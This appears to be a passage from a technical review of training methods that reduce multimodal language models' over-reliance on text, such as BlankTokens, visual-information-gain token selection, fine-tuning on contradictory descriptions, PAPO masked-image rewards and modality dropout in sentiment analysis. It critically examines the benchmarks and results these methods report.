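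Blanking one token in five is a mild intervention after the opening words, because the four tokens before a given word are all visible 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

Ghatkesar and Venkatesh built their model from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024, and trained it in three stages. They used BlankTokens only in the second stage, which trained the whole model on general multimodal data. The last stage, instruction tuning, used complete text. They also combined BlankTokens with a visual loss that trains the language model's features at each image position to match those of a second image encoder.

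The table shows percentage accuracy on SpatialEval, a spatial reasoning benchmark. Each row adds one change to the row above, and the last column is the plain average of the other four.

| Training | Grid | Maze | Map | Photographs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.5 | 15.1 | 44.1 | 50.4 | 36.0 |
| Visual loss | 31.3 | 17.0 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 38.8 |
| BlankTokens | 30.1 | 22.9 | 47.1 | 52.6 | 38.2 |
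| Synthetic pictures | 41.1 | 26.3 | 55.2 | 53.3 | 44.0 |

BlankTokens raised maze accuracy by 5.9 points but lowered accuracy on the other three tasks by 1.2 to 3.7 points. Ghatkesar and Venkatesh still report an overall improvement because they divide each score by the baseline's score before averaging. The baseline scored so low on mazes that one point there counts more than three times as much as one point on photographs.

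The maze result is doubtful because both scores, 17.0 and 22.9, are below chance. *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, gives most maze questions four answer options and one kind only two, so guessing should score at least 25%. A model can score below chance if it favours a wrong option or if the scoring program fails to recognise its answers. Fixing either problem would raise the score even if the model read mazes no better than before.

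A second measure is slightly more favourable. On captions that depend heavily on the picture, the next-token loss was 3.59 for the baseline, 3.54 with the visual loss and 3.48 with both the visual loss and BlankTokens. Adding BlankTokens made the correct token about 6% more probable on average. But Ghatkesar and Venkatesh did not test BlankTokens without the visual loss, and they ran no conflict test, so there is little evidence that blanking words reduces text over-reliance.

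### Training where the picture helps

Random blanking treats "red" and "the" alike, although only "red" depends on the picture. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, measure the dependence and use it to choose what to train on. Their visual information gain (VIG) is the amount by which the picture lowers the loss:

VIG = L(A | Q) − L(A | Q, I)

Here L is the average cross-entropy loss over the tokens of the answer A, Q is the question and I is the image. For the loss without the image, they blur the picture until its content disappears. The gain of a whole answer is the average of the gains of its tokens, and each token's gain is

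ln (probability with the picture / probability with the blurred picture)

If the picture raises the probability of "red" from 0.1 to 0.8, the gain is ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08. If "the" has a probability of 0.9 with or without the picture, the gain is 0. In Lee and Hwang's examples, the gain was 6.08 for "black", 4.22 for "sitting" and 0.01 for "of". A sentence about a white cat had an average gain of 0.923 with the right photograph, 0.409 with a photograph of a cat that was not white, and −0.520 with a photograph of a dog.

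RUBi and learned-mixin use a similar idea but need a second predictor during training. Lee and Hwang score the data once, before instruction tuning, with the model they are about to tune.

The selection then works in two steps:

1. Rank all the examples that contain a picture by VIG and keep the top 70%. The lowest gain among them becomes the threshold τ.
2. Within those examples, compute the loss only on tokens whose own gain is at least τ. The other tokens remain in the input as context.

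Examples without pictures stay in the training set unchanged.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model, the threshold τ was −0.021. Because this is negative, words such as "of" pass it even though the picture doesn't help the model predict them. For this model, the method mainly removes tokens that the picture made harder to predict, although Lee and Hwang describe it as training exclusively on visually informative tokens. The rule was much stricter for the 13-billion-parameter version, where τ was 0.046 and only 21% of the answer tokens counted towards the loss.

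A negative threshold also means that, for at least 30% of the examples, the clear picture made the correct answer less probable than the blurred one did. This may reflect the model as much as the data, because its developers had trained only the adapter between its frozen image encoder and frozen language model before scoring.

### Results of the selection

Lee and Hwang tested four models, and selective training improved all of them on every visual and hallucination benchmark. The table shows an ablation on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last two columns give the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the picture and the percentage of answers on MMHal, a hallucination benchmark, that contain invented content. Lower is better for both.

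| Training data | MM-Vet | MMBench | DocVQA | Captions with invented objects | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28.62 | 65.46 | 22.31 | 52.93 | 71.25 |
| Random 70% | 27.27 | 55.97 | 21.38 | 53.11 | 71.33 |
| Top 70% by gain | 32.29 | 57.56 | 22.06 | 52.10 | 63.54 |
| Top 70%, selected tokens | 32.71 | 66.33 | 22.51 | 47.00 | 62.78 |

Comparing the two middle rows isolates the effect of choosing examples by their gain, which lowered the MMHal error rate by almost 8 points and raised the MM-Vet score by 5. Token selection accounted for most of the fall in invented objects.

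The MMBench scores are odd. Discarding a random 30% of the data lowered the score by 9.5 points, a loss that Lee and Hwang call marginal. Token selection then recovered all of it, even though the model trained on fewer tokens. The final improvement of 0.87 points means little until someone explains that pattern.

Selection also changed the mix of tasks. It kept 98.4% of the examples from OCR-VQA, which require reading text in pictures, but only 44.2% of those from GQA. The random subset should have kept roughly the original mix, so some of the selected subset's advantage may come from its mix of tasks rather than from the choice of individual examples.

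The most relevant result comes from a conflict test that pairs a picture with a misleading description. Lee and Hwang took the test from *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025). LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 77.9% with no description and 32.1% with a misleading one. After selective training, it scored 78.2% and 42.3%, respectively. Accuracy with a misleading description also rose from 36.8% to 42.9% in the 13-billion-parameter version and from 30.5% to 39.3% in another model, ShareGPT4V.

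The selected training data were not designed to contain misleading descriptions, so learning from visually informative words seems to reduce a different form of text over-reliance as well. But the effect is limited, since the 7-billion-parameter model still lost 36 points when the description was wrong. Lee and Hwang did not report accuracy with a correct description, so it is unclear whether the model became better at checking text against the picture or relied less on descriptions in general. Its scores on text-only benchmarks hardly changed, but those benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning without a picture, so they can't distinguish the two explanations.

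Scoring the data took about six hours on eight graphics cards. That is close to the seven hours that instruction tuning took on eight more powerful ones, though other training runs can reuse the scores.

### The text preference ratio

Deng and colleagues designed their test to compare correct, false and irrelevant text. They collected 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and screenshots of web pages. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote one description that leads to the right answer and another that leads to a wrong one. For instance, a question about the green vegetable on a pizza came with a sentence about either pepper slices or broccoli florets. The irrelevant text was a passage from Wikipedia. The prompt warned the models that the text could be wrong.

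To calculate the text preference ratio, the researchers ask each question with the picture alone, with the text alone and with both. They keep only the questions for which the first two answers differ. Then

TPR = p_text / (p_text + p_image)

where p_text is the share of these questions on which the answer to both inputs equals the text-only answer, and p_image is the share on which it equals the picture-only answer. If 60 answers in 100 follow the text, 20 follow the picture and 20 match neither, the ratio is 60/80, or 75%.

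Accuracy is a safer measure than the ratio. A high ratio is a fault only when the text is wrong, and a low ratio can be misleading because it leaves out answers that match neither source. Deng and colleagues counted only exact matches, so they would have left out an answer that took its content from the text but worded it differently. With contradictory text, Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29% on everyday photographs, but its accuracy fell by 35 points. GPT-4o mini had a higher ratio, 52%, but lost only 18 points.

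The ten models tested date from 2024, and contradictory text affected them very differently. On everyday photographs, it lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 79.45% to 28.69%, while Claude Sonnet's rose slightly, from 66.88% to 68.17%. Telling LLaVA-NeXT-7B to focus on the image raised its accuracy with contradictory text only to 34.27%.

### Fine-tuning on true and false descriptions

Deng and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on just 1,000 examples, divided equally among five types:

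- text with no picture
- ordinary questions about a picture
- picture questions with a matching description
- picture questions with a contradictory description
- picture questions with an irrelevant passage

The 200 contradictory examples penalise the model directly for following the text when it conflicts with the picture, which modality dropout does not do. As in the dog classifier, a misleading caption also gives the image encoder a stronger training signal than a hidden caption does.

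All the picture questions in the training set came from VQA v2, the dataset of everyday photographs. The table shows per cent accuracy on that dataset and three others, before and after fine-tuning. The last column is calculated from Deng and colleagues' figures, as explained below.

| Test | Model | No description | Matching | Contradictory | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | LLaVA-NeXT | 79.45 → 77.48 | 92.32 → 87.56 | 28.69 → 71.25 | 10% |
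| | Qwen2-VL | 85.51 → 84.18 | 92.76 → 87.01 | 50.79 → 82.72 | 15% |
| Documents | LLaVA-NeXT | 53.60 → 52.20 | 90.80 → 75.50 | 10.00 → 42.80 | 32% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 90.50 → 90.30 | 95.10 → 93.10 | 57.50 → 84.30 | 7% |
| Mathematics | LLaVA-NeXT | 35.80 → 35.30 | 74.80 → 68.70 | 19.70 → 23.50 | 62% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 55.40 → 58.50 | 77.80 → 74.00 | 28.90 → 40.30 | 25% |
| Web pages | LLaVA-NeXT | 78.60 → 81.36 | 77.56 → 78.32 | 62.52 → 69.48 | – |
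| | Qwen2-VL | 89.68 → 89.44 | 88.92 → 90.08 | 86.48 → 88.76 | – |

On photographs paired with contradictory text, LLaVA-NeXT gained 42.6 points and Qwen2-VL gained 31.9. These are among the largest reductions in text over-reliance by any training method in a direct conflict test, and they required very little data.

Much of the improvement carried over to scanned documents, but less to mathematics, where LLaVA-NeXT gained only 3.8 points. A model that cannot solve a problem from the figure has no better source than the text. On web pages, where the task was to identify the brand and the text was the page's HTML, LLaVA-NeXT improved most with irrelevant text, from 16.28% to 69.08%. Its starting score with contradictory HTML is uncertain because the paper gives both 55.32% and 62.52%.

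### The cost of distrusting helpful text

Fine-tuning made both models worse at using correct descriptions. On photographs, a matching description raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy by 12.9 points before fine-tuning and by 10.1 afterwards. For Qwen2-VL, the gain fell from 7.3 points to 2.8. The largest absolute loss was on documents, where LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy with a matching description fell by 15.3 points. That model reads documents poorly, so ignoring a good description lowers its accuracy more.

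Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often descriptions are wrong. Suppose that a share c of descriptions are contradictory and the rest match the picture. Fine-tuning then pays off when

c > loss / (loss + gain)

where the loss is the fall in accuracy with matching text and the gain is the rise with contradictory text. For LLaVA-NeXT on photographs, that is 4.76 / (4.76 + 42.56), or about 10%. The break-even column lists the results. If 2% of captions were wrong, fine-tuning would lower accuracy in all six rows for photographs, documents and mathematics. If an attacker wrote a third of them, it would raise accuracy in five of the six. On web pages it helped with both kinds of text, so there is no break-even point.

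Deng and colleagues summarise their results by averaging accuracy over matching, contradictory and irrelevant text. On photographs, this average rises from 66.81 to 78.71% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 75.75 to 84.58% for Qwen2-VL. Contradictory descriptions make up a third of the average, which is far more than most users would meet.

The training data help to explain this drawback. In every example with a picture, the picture supports the correct answer, whether or not the description is accurate. A model could therefore do well on all of these examples by ignoring the descriptions. Only the examples without a picture require it to take the answer from the text.

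An ablation fits this explanation. When Deng and colleagues left out the text-only examples but kept the total number the same, LLaVA-NeXT tended to reject text whether or not it was helpful. With the full mixture, it learned to discriminate, and its text preference ratio on photographs fell from 86% to 60% for matching descriptions and to 20% for contradictory ones. More fine-tuning data lowered the ratio further for contradictory text but left it fairly steady for matching text.

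Adding examples to the training mixture that pair a blurred or incomplete picture with a correct description might preserve more of the benefit, because the model would sometimes have to trust the text to succeed. Deng and colleagues did not try this.

### The data-imbalance theorem

Deng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for text bias, based on how much more text than multimodal data these models train on. Let N be the number of text-only training examples and M the number of multimodal ones. Under their assumptions, and leaving out constants, the expected losses on new data are, with high probability, at most

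text: A_text + M/(N + M) × C + S

multimodal: A_multi + N/(N + M) × C + S

Each A is the lowest loss the model could reach on that kind of data. C is the largest possible gap between the two losses at any single setting of the weights, and S is a sampling error that shrinks as the total amount of data grows. If there are 99 text examples for every multimodal one, the text bound includes 1% of C and the multimodal bound includes 99%.

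The theorem only weakly supports the conclusion that imbalance makes models trust text over pictures. Both expressions are upper limits on a loss, and a higher limit does not mean a higher loss. The proof also assumes that the model trains on all the data in one pool, whereas developers usually train the language model first and add pictures later. Most importantly, the multimodal examples contain both text and pictures, so a high loss on them could come from the model misusing either input.

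The theorem also does not imply that developers should remove text from fine-tuning, where the text-only examples turned out to be useful. It concerns proportions across all of training, which 200 examples do not affect.

### Evidence from newer models

Several papers from 2026 find text bias in models newer than the two that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, tracked predictions from layer to layer in five models. When picture and text disagreed, the models often favoured the picture's answer in their middle layers, then switched to the text's answer in later layers. Of the failures, 85% involved a shift towards the text. A test-time correction that required no training raised accuracy on conflict tests by up to 9.4 points.

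If the right answer is already present inside the model, training only has to change which source determines the output in the final layers. This might explain why 1,000 examples had such a large effect on photographs. It would also explain the weaker effect on mathematics, where the model had often failed to work out the answer from the picture.

*When Words Speak Louder than Images* reaches a similar conclusion from tests of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 models. In one picture, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model must complete the sentence "Some women are playing __ on the beach." When a model guessed wrong from the sentence alone and kept that guess after seeing the picture, it could still confirm in 64 to 93% of cases that the correct item was in the picture. But it correctly rejected the false alternative, here that the women were playing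 volleyball, in only 16 to 30% of cases. When the picture had corrected the guess, the rejection rate was 53 to 61%. Contradictory descriptions train this kind of rejection more directly than blanked words do.

The type of false text matters too. In *When Helpful Text Hurts*, Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) kept the picture, question and answer options fixed and varied only the accompanying text. The most harmful text was relevant to the question, false about the picture and consistent with one particular wrong option. It lowered accuracy by up to 53.1%, while text that was irrelevant to the question or only loosely tied to the picture generally lowered it less. Deng and colleagues wrote all their contradictory descriptions to lead to a specific wrong answer, so their tests are probably close to the worst case, and ordinary captioning mistakes should do less harm.

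Le and colleagues kept their models' weights fixed, and Li and colleagues' correction involves no training, so neither study tests whether Deng and colleagues' fine-tuning would work as well on newer models. Zhou and colleagues came closest to a replication by training seven models with missing or misleading captions, which roughly halved the rate at which new captions misled them. The training set also included questions about the text, so the models still had to use the text to answer those correctly.

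## Rewarding answers that depend on the image: masked pictures in reinforcement learning

Blanking words and adding misleading descriptions change the text that the model learns to reproduce or answer from. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own reasoning and answers, and a simple program checks each final result against a known one. Several groups have modified this training to also favour answers that depend on the picture.

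The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, say five, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of the five are right, the mean is 0.4, so each right answer gets about 1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8. Training then makes answers with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting away from the original model keep training stable.

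### Why a correct answer is not enough

Every token in an answer gets the same credit. A model that guesses a side's length from the wording therefore gets as much reward as one that reads it from the diagram.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, measured how much a model can learn this way without useful images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and in one condition replaced every training diagram with a grey rectangle. On test problems with real diagrams, the model trained on real diagrams gained 23.8 points over the base model, and the one trained on grey rectangles gained 12.5, or 52% as much. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the share was 78%. Learning the answer format doesn't explain this, because the share was still 51% on questions where the smaller base model already gave a readable answer.

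Both 3-billion-parameter models needed the diagrams at test time and gained no more than 4 points without them. A missing-input test would therefore have suggested that the grey-trained model had learned to use pictures, even though its training had contained none.

Longer training on real diagrams weakened the model's ability to find a named point on a plot and read its coordinates. Over 400 steps, accuracy on this task fell from 45.5% to about 41%, while benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%.

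### Scoring the same answer twice

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) began *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* by reading 200 wrong answers from a model trained with GRPO. They classed 67% as perception errors, such as attaching the label x to the wrong side of a triangle. That figure doesn't measure text over-reliance, since a model can use a diagram and still misread it.

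Their method, PAPO, adds a term to GRPO's objective. After the model has written an answer, the program divides the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and blackens each with a probability of 60%. It then runs the same answer through the model again, this time with the masked picture, and compares the probabilities:

r = π(o | q, I) / π(o | q, I_masked)

Here o is the answer, q the question, I the full picture and π the probability the model gives. The program maximises

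GRPO objective + γ × (r − ln r − 1)

where γ sets the strength of the new term. The term is zero when masking makes no difference and positive otherwise. PAPO applies it to every token, as in this invented example about the length of a side.

| Word in the answer | Probability, full picture | Probability, masked picture | r | r − ln r − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| "12", correct | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.61 |
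| "15", a misreading | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 3.21 |
| "12", with a worse masked guess | 0.8 | 0.02 | 40 | 35.31 |

The logarithm of r is close to the visual information gain that Lee and Hwang used to select training words. PAPO instead trains the model to increase it, which is riskier. In the third row, the misreading scores higher on the term than the correct reading because the term doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Only the ordinary reward distinguishes them. In the last row, the term has grown more than twentyfold, although the model reads the full picture no better than before.

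The printed formula also doesn't quite estimate the KL divergence between the two predictions, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way. The standard estimator uses the inverse ratio, masked over full. Over answers that the model wrote with the full picture, this ratio averages 1, so it cancels the −1, which the printed ratio does not do, and leaves only the logarithm, which averages to the divergence. With the inverse ratio, the last row would be 2.71 instead of 35.31, so the term would grow far more slowly, though still without limit.

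Modality dropout trains the model to answer correctly without the hidden input, whereas PAPO gives no extra credit for an answer the model would still guess with the picture masked. The two ideas may still be compatible. NoisyRollout, which generates some training answers from moderately distorted pictures, raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 47.9% to 50.6%, slightly above PAPO's 49.9%. Combining NoisyRollout with PAPO raised it to 51.9%.

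### Gains and their baselines

Wang and colleagues trained models on about 39,000 questions with pictures and tested them on eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, science and logic. They grouped the benchmarks by how much the question text reveals about the picture. The table shows mean percentage accuracy before and after adding PAPO's term. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for drifting from the original model and skips questions for which the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

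| Base model and algorithm | General tasks | Vision-dependent tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 51.9 → 53.4 | 43.0 → 45.6 | 47.9 → 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 62.5 → 63.5 | 54.1 → 59.4 | 58.8 → 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 55.0 → 57.1 | 49.1 → 52.9 | 52.4 → 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 57.6 → 65.8 | 51.8 → 59.8 | 55.0 → 63.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 49.1 → 51.4 | 44.0 → 46.7 | 46.8 → 49.3 |

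Wang and colleagues report these as overall relative gains of 4.4 to 17.5%. Accuracy rose in 43 of the 45 individual comparisons. It fell from 68.12 to 66.79% for the 7B model trained with GRPO on We-Math, a set of visual mathematics problems, and from 66.83 to 64.09% for the 3B model trained with DAPO on MMK12.

The largest gain, 8.2 points for the 7B model with DAPO, is mostly due to a weak baseline, because training without PAPO collapsed in its later stages. When Wang and colleagues added an entropy penalty to stabilise DAPO, the baseline reached 62.3%, which left PAPO less than a point ahead.

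The 7B result with GRPO has a similar problem. Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model raised accuracy from 58.8% to 61.3%, and adding PAPO to that version raised it only to 61.5%. In the 3B model, adding PAPO to the version without the penalty raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.2%. PAPO therefore clearly helped the smaller model, but much of its apparent benefit in the larger one may come from a poorly tuned baseline.

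Gains were usually larger on vision-dependent tasks, as expected if the perception term worked as intended. But in the 7B model with GRPO, three-quarters of the gain on these tasks came from one benchmark, counting objects in synthetic scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The other three vision-dependent benchmarks gained 1.7 points on average. Counting also improves for other reasons, since the DAPO baseline scored 90.1% without any perception term.

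Wang and colleagues found 30.5% fewer perception errors after PAPO training. They also tracked 60 questions that the GRPO model had misread. The PAPO model answered 41% of them correctly, also misread 24%, and made a different kind of error on 25% (the published shares add up to 90%). The GRPO model might also have answered some of these questions correctly on a second attempt, because the models sample their answers.

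### How the term leads to collapse

The reward for a correct answer is at most 1, but the perception term has no upper limit. If a word has a probability of 0.5 with the full picture and 0.0005 with the masked one, the ratio r is 1,000 and the term as printed is about 992. Even multiplied by a γ of 0.02, this is nearly 20, so a model can gain more by making the two predictions differ than by solving the problem.

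In the runs that collapsed, the models began to insert strings of irrelevant words and numbers into their reasoning. The effect of masking also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token as in a model trained with plain GRPO. The results were therefore sensitive to the choice of γ. In the 3B model, average accuracy rose from 48.6% with γ at 0.005 to 49.3% at 0.01 and 49.9% at 0.02, then fell to 34.4% at 0.04. The 7B model collapsed at 0.02.

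The entropy of the model's predictions rose as a collapse developed, both with the full picture and with the masked one. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for each:

η₁ × H(full) + η₂ × H(masked)

H is the average of −ln π over the tokens of the answer, although the paper prints it without the minus sign. The penalty discourages an easy way to raise r without using the picture any better, in which the model spreads its masked prediction over thousands of words so that each gets a low probability.

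With both penalties, the 7B model trained stably at a γ of 0.02 and reached 61.7%. Penalising only the full-picture entropy gave 61.1%, and a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model gave 60.4%. Penalising only the masked entropy delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The penalties do not cap the term, since the model can confidently predict a different word from the masked picture and still give the original word almost no probability. At a γ of 0.04, training collapsed even with both penalties.

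How the program hides the picture also affects the gain. With γ at 0.01, the 3B model's relative gain on vision-dependent tasks was 2.3% when 40% of the patches were black, 4.5% at 60%, 2.7% at 80% and 2.3% when the whole picture was black. Wang and colleagues suggest that a fully black picture teaches the model to respond to the presence of an image regardless of its content. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) points to another cause, the strangeness of a black picture. It tested a related method, which scored 84.7 on a test of invented objects with a black picture and 86.9 with the picture left intact but the text's attention to it blocked, which hides the picture just as completely.

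PAPO needs no extra labels, but the second scoring made each training step 19% longer for the 3B model and 42% longer for the 7B model.

### Sensitivity and correct use

A model can react strongly to missing patches without using the picture correctly. Black squares are easy to detect, so the model could learn to become less certain whenever they appear and still rely on the text when the picture is intact. Modality dropout has a similar problem, because a network could learn to use the picture only when the caption is missing.

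Wang and colleagues did not run a conflict test, so PAPO's effect on text over-reliance in the strict sense is unknown. Some benefit is plausible, because masking the image would barely change an answer copied from a false caption, and the new term would therefore add little reward for it. They did test for the opposite problem, reliance on an irrelevant picture. On text-only questions paired with images of random noise, PAPO scored 40.7% against GRPO's 39.3% in the 3B model, and 50.6% against 50.8% in the 7B model. The models did not lose their ability to work from text, at least in this test.

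*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test, with 687 pairs of pictures in which a small edit changes the right answer to the same question. It did not cover PAPO, but it included five models that others had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning and that can use tools such as zooming in. The original model answered both pictures correctly in 9.2% of pairs, and the five later ones did so in 7.1 to 10.6%. Among pairs where a model got at least one picture right, the original gave the same answer to both pictures 53.0% of the time, and the others did so 42.6 to 53.0% of the time. Newer models did far better. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 81.2% of pairs and repeated its answer in 7.3%.

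Another objection is that PAPO applies its term to too many words. *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2026) points out that PAPO pushes apart the probabilities even of the many words in an answer that have nothing to do with the masked input. It argues that this makes training unstable and lets a model satisfy the term by shifting the probabilities of unrelated words. Its method applies the term only to words that state evidence from the masked input. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest selecting words more finely in future work.

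### Direct comparisons with PAPO

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CFPO*, report results 1.32 to 2.13% better than PAPO's. Their method finds the parts of the image that receive unusually high attention from the question's words, and replaces the information from those parts with an average over the whole image. They consider random black patches too coarse to isolate the details behind an answer. Wang and colleagues found that masking random patches worked better than masking the most conspicuous objects, but they chose those objects with a separate vision model that was not given the question.

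*Perception Without Engagement* (2026) applies a similar term to video, but blocks the gradient through the prediction from the altered video. Training then cannot widen the gap by directly making that prediction worse, the trick shown in the last row of the example.

PAPO did less well in an independent retraining. In *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, Cho, Park and Park (2026) trained it and several rivals on Geometry3K and tested them on seven benchmarks. PAPO averaged 35.5% against GRPO's 35.2% in the 3B model, and 41.1% against 42.0% in the 7B model. Their runs trained only small sets of added weights and lasted 16 steps, whereas Wang and colleagues saw early gains from about step 25, so these results are weak evidence about longer training.

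In Cho and colleagues' own method, MSPO, the model answers separate questions about the picture, such as the length of a side. These answers train only the vision encoder, while correct final answers train the rest of the network. MSPO averaged 37.2% with the 3B model and 44.0% with the 7B model. Unlike PAPO's term, it checks directly whether the model has read the picture correctly, but someone has to prepare the questions. On new problems, the 3B model answered about 63% of such questions correctly after training with MSPO and 61% after training with PAPO, so MSPO's advantage in perception was small.

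### Making the reward depend on looking

Researchers can also choose tasks on which a model cannot earn the reward without the picture, instead of adding a term. In *MMRPT*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) hide one word at a time in a caption, choosing words that seem to need the image, and reward the model for supplying the missing word. The method resembles BlankTokens but chooses the words more carefully. Accuracy rose on 13 of 14 pairings of model and benchmark, mostly by 0.5 to 1.5 points, but the team ran no conflict test either.

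Ye and colleagues kept ordinary GRPO but trained on plots they had drawn of labelled points, with questions such as the horizontal position of the lowest point. They asked each question about two plots, usually with different answers, so the wording alone was almost useless. On new plots with 20 points, more than any in training, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey rectangles instead of the plots produced almost none of this gain, in contrast to the result on Geometry3K.

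They then added to each prompt a caption from which the model could work out the answer, and left the plots in place. After 30 steps the model earned nearly the full reward, but on new plots without captions it gained only 12.0 points, against 32.3 for a model trained without captions. As in the dog classifier, the model could earn the reward from the text, which kept it from learning to read the plot.

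Training only on these plots lowered accuracy on ordinary picture questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. When the plots made up a third of the training data, accuracy on ordinary questions was 51.9%, and the model kept over 80% of the gain on plots.

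## Random masking in a language-model fusion system: clips where the words mislead

In sentiment analysis, the question is always whether the speaker's sentiment is positive or negative, so researchers can hide a clip's whole transcript and still train a language model on the clip. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model this way and tested it on clips where the words mislead.

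In the base system, LLM-Fusion, separate tools turn the transcript, voice and face into three sequences of 50 feature vectors each. These go into Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, together with a prompt that lists the available inputs. Four extra tokens collect the result, and a small output layer turns them into a sentiment score. When an input is missing, copies of a learned placeholder fill its 50 positions.

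Each time a clip comes up in training, the program picks one of the seven non-empty combinations of inputs with equal probability and hides the rest. It therefore hides each input 43% of the time, and a given clip appears complete only about four times in 30 passes through the data. This rate of modality dropout is high compared with ModDrop, which hid each channel 10% of the time, and the TRAVLR experiments, which hid the caption in 25% of examples.

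### Right without the words, wrong with them

Wang and colleagues sorted the test clips of four datasets by what each input conveys on its own. Human annotators had already rated words, voice and face separately for the Chinese datasets CH-SIMS and CH-SIMSv2. For CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI, the ratings came from small networks that each received one input. In a conflict case, the words clearly suggest the wrong sentiment while the voice or face clearly suggests the right one.

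The table shows LLM-Fusion's accuracy in per cent, first on the conflict cases and then on all clips that are not neutral.

| Dataset | Conflict cases | Conflict, all inputs | Conflict, text removed | All clips, text alone | All clips, text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI | 36 | 22.2 | 63.0 | 79.1 | 53.9 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 20 | 16.7 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 67.3 |
| CH-SIMS | 31 | 38.7 | 68.8 | 77.0 | 70.4 |
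| CH-SIMSv2 | 73 | 59.4 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 72.9 |

With all inputs present, the system was right on 90 to 98% of clips where the inputs agreed, but on only 17 to 59% of clips where they conflicted. Without the text, it was right on 63 to 87% of the conflicting clips. Wang and colleagues conclude that the system can use the other inputs but overrides them when text is present.

The selection of clips exaggerates the contrast. Conflict cases are by definition clips where the words suggest the wrong answer and another input suggests the right one, so any system that usually relies on the words will do badly on them. Relying on the words is reasonable on CMU-MOSI, since predictions from voice and face alone are correct on only 53.9% of all clips. Even an ideal observer would rely on the words in the conflict cases if it could not tell which clips were exceptions.

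The Chinese datasets provide better evidence because people rated the inputs, and voice and face together are only six or seven points less accurate than the words. LLM-Fusion followed the words less often on these datasets, as a model that weights its inputs sensibly should, but on CH-SIMSv2 adding the text still lowered its score on the conflict cases by 24 points.

Larger language models did not clearly help. Wang and colleagues tested five models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on CH-SIMS. Accuracy on the conflict cases ranged from 35.5 to 46.8%, falling with size in one model family and rising in another. The comparison covers 31 clips and a narrow range of sizes, so it is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

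### What the masking contributed

Wang and colleagues did not train a version of LLM-Fusion on complete clips only, so their study cannot show whether masking changed how much the system relied on the words. In their closest comparison, they gave each training clip one fixed combination of inputs for the whole run. This lowered the average correlation between predicted and true sentiment by 0.014 to 0.030, but the comparison is between two kinds of masking, and they did not report conflict accuracy for it.

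The results show that a system can still follow misleading words after heavy masking. LLM-Fusion had to judge clips without text on 43% of its training visits, and it learned to do this fairly well on three of the four datasets. But its prompt lists which inputs are present, so it could easily have learned one rule for clips with a transcript and another for clips without. The TRAVLR models showed a similar pattern.

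Two other sentiment studies do include a control without masking. Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, hid stretches of text, sound or video during training. On test clips with missing stretches, the average error was 0.597 after training with this masking and 0.607 after training without it, on a scale from −3 to 3. The difference is about as large as the variation between training runs.

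Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AffectVerse*, added a module to the multimodal language model Qwen2.5-Omni that predicts how a speaker's voice and face will develop. Dropping one of those two inputs 15% of the time reduced the harm from a missing input by 63%, but lowered performance on complete clips by 0.57 points. At 30%, performance on complete clips fell by 1.95 points. They never dropped the text, and the speech-recognition results suggest that hiding only the other inputs could increase dependence on the text. Neither study measured the effect of masking on clips with conflicting inputs.

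### Building a set of misleading clips

Because the conflict sets are small, Wang and colleagues also built a larger one, MR-Bench-H, from seven collections of clips. It contains 620 clips in which the words mislead, as in sarcasm or a polite refusal, and 280 in which a facial expression or gesture misleads. In one clip with misleading words, a child beams while saying that their grandfather is there to scold their father.

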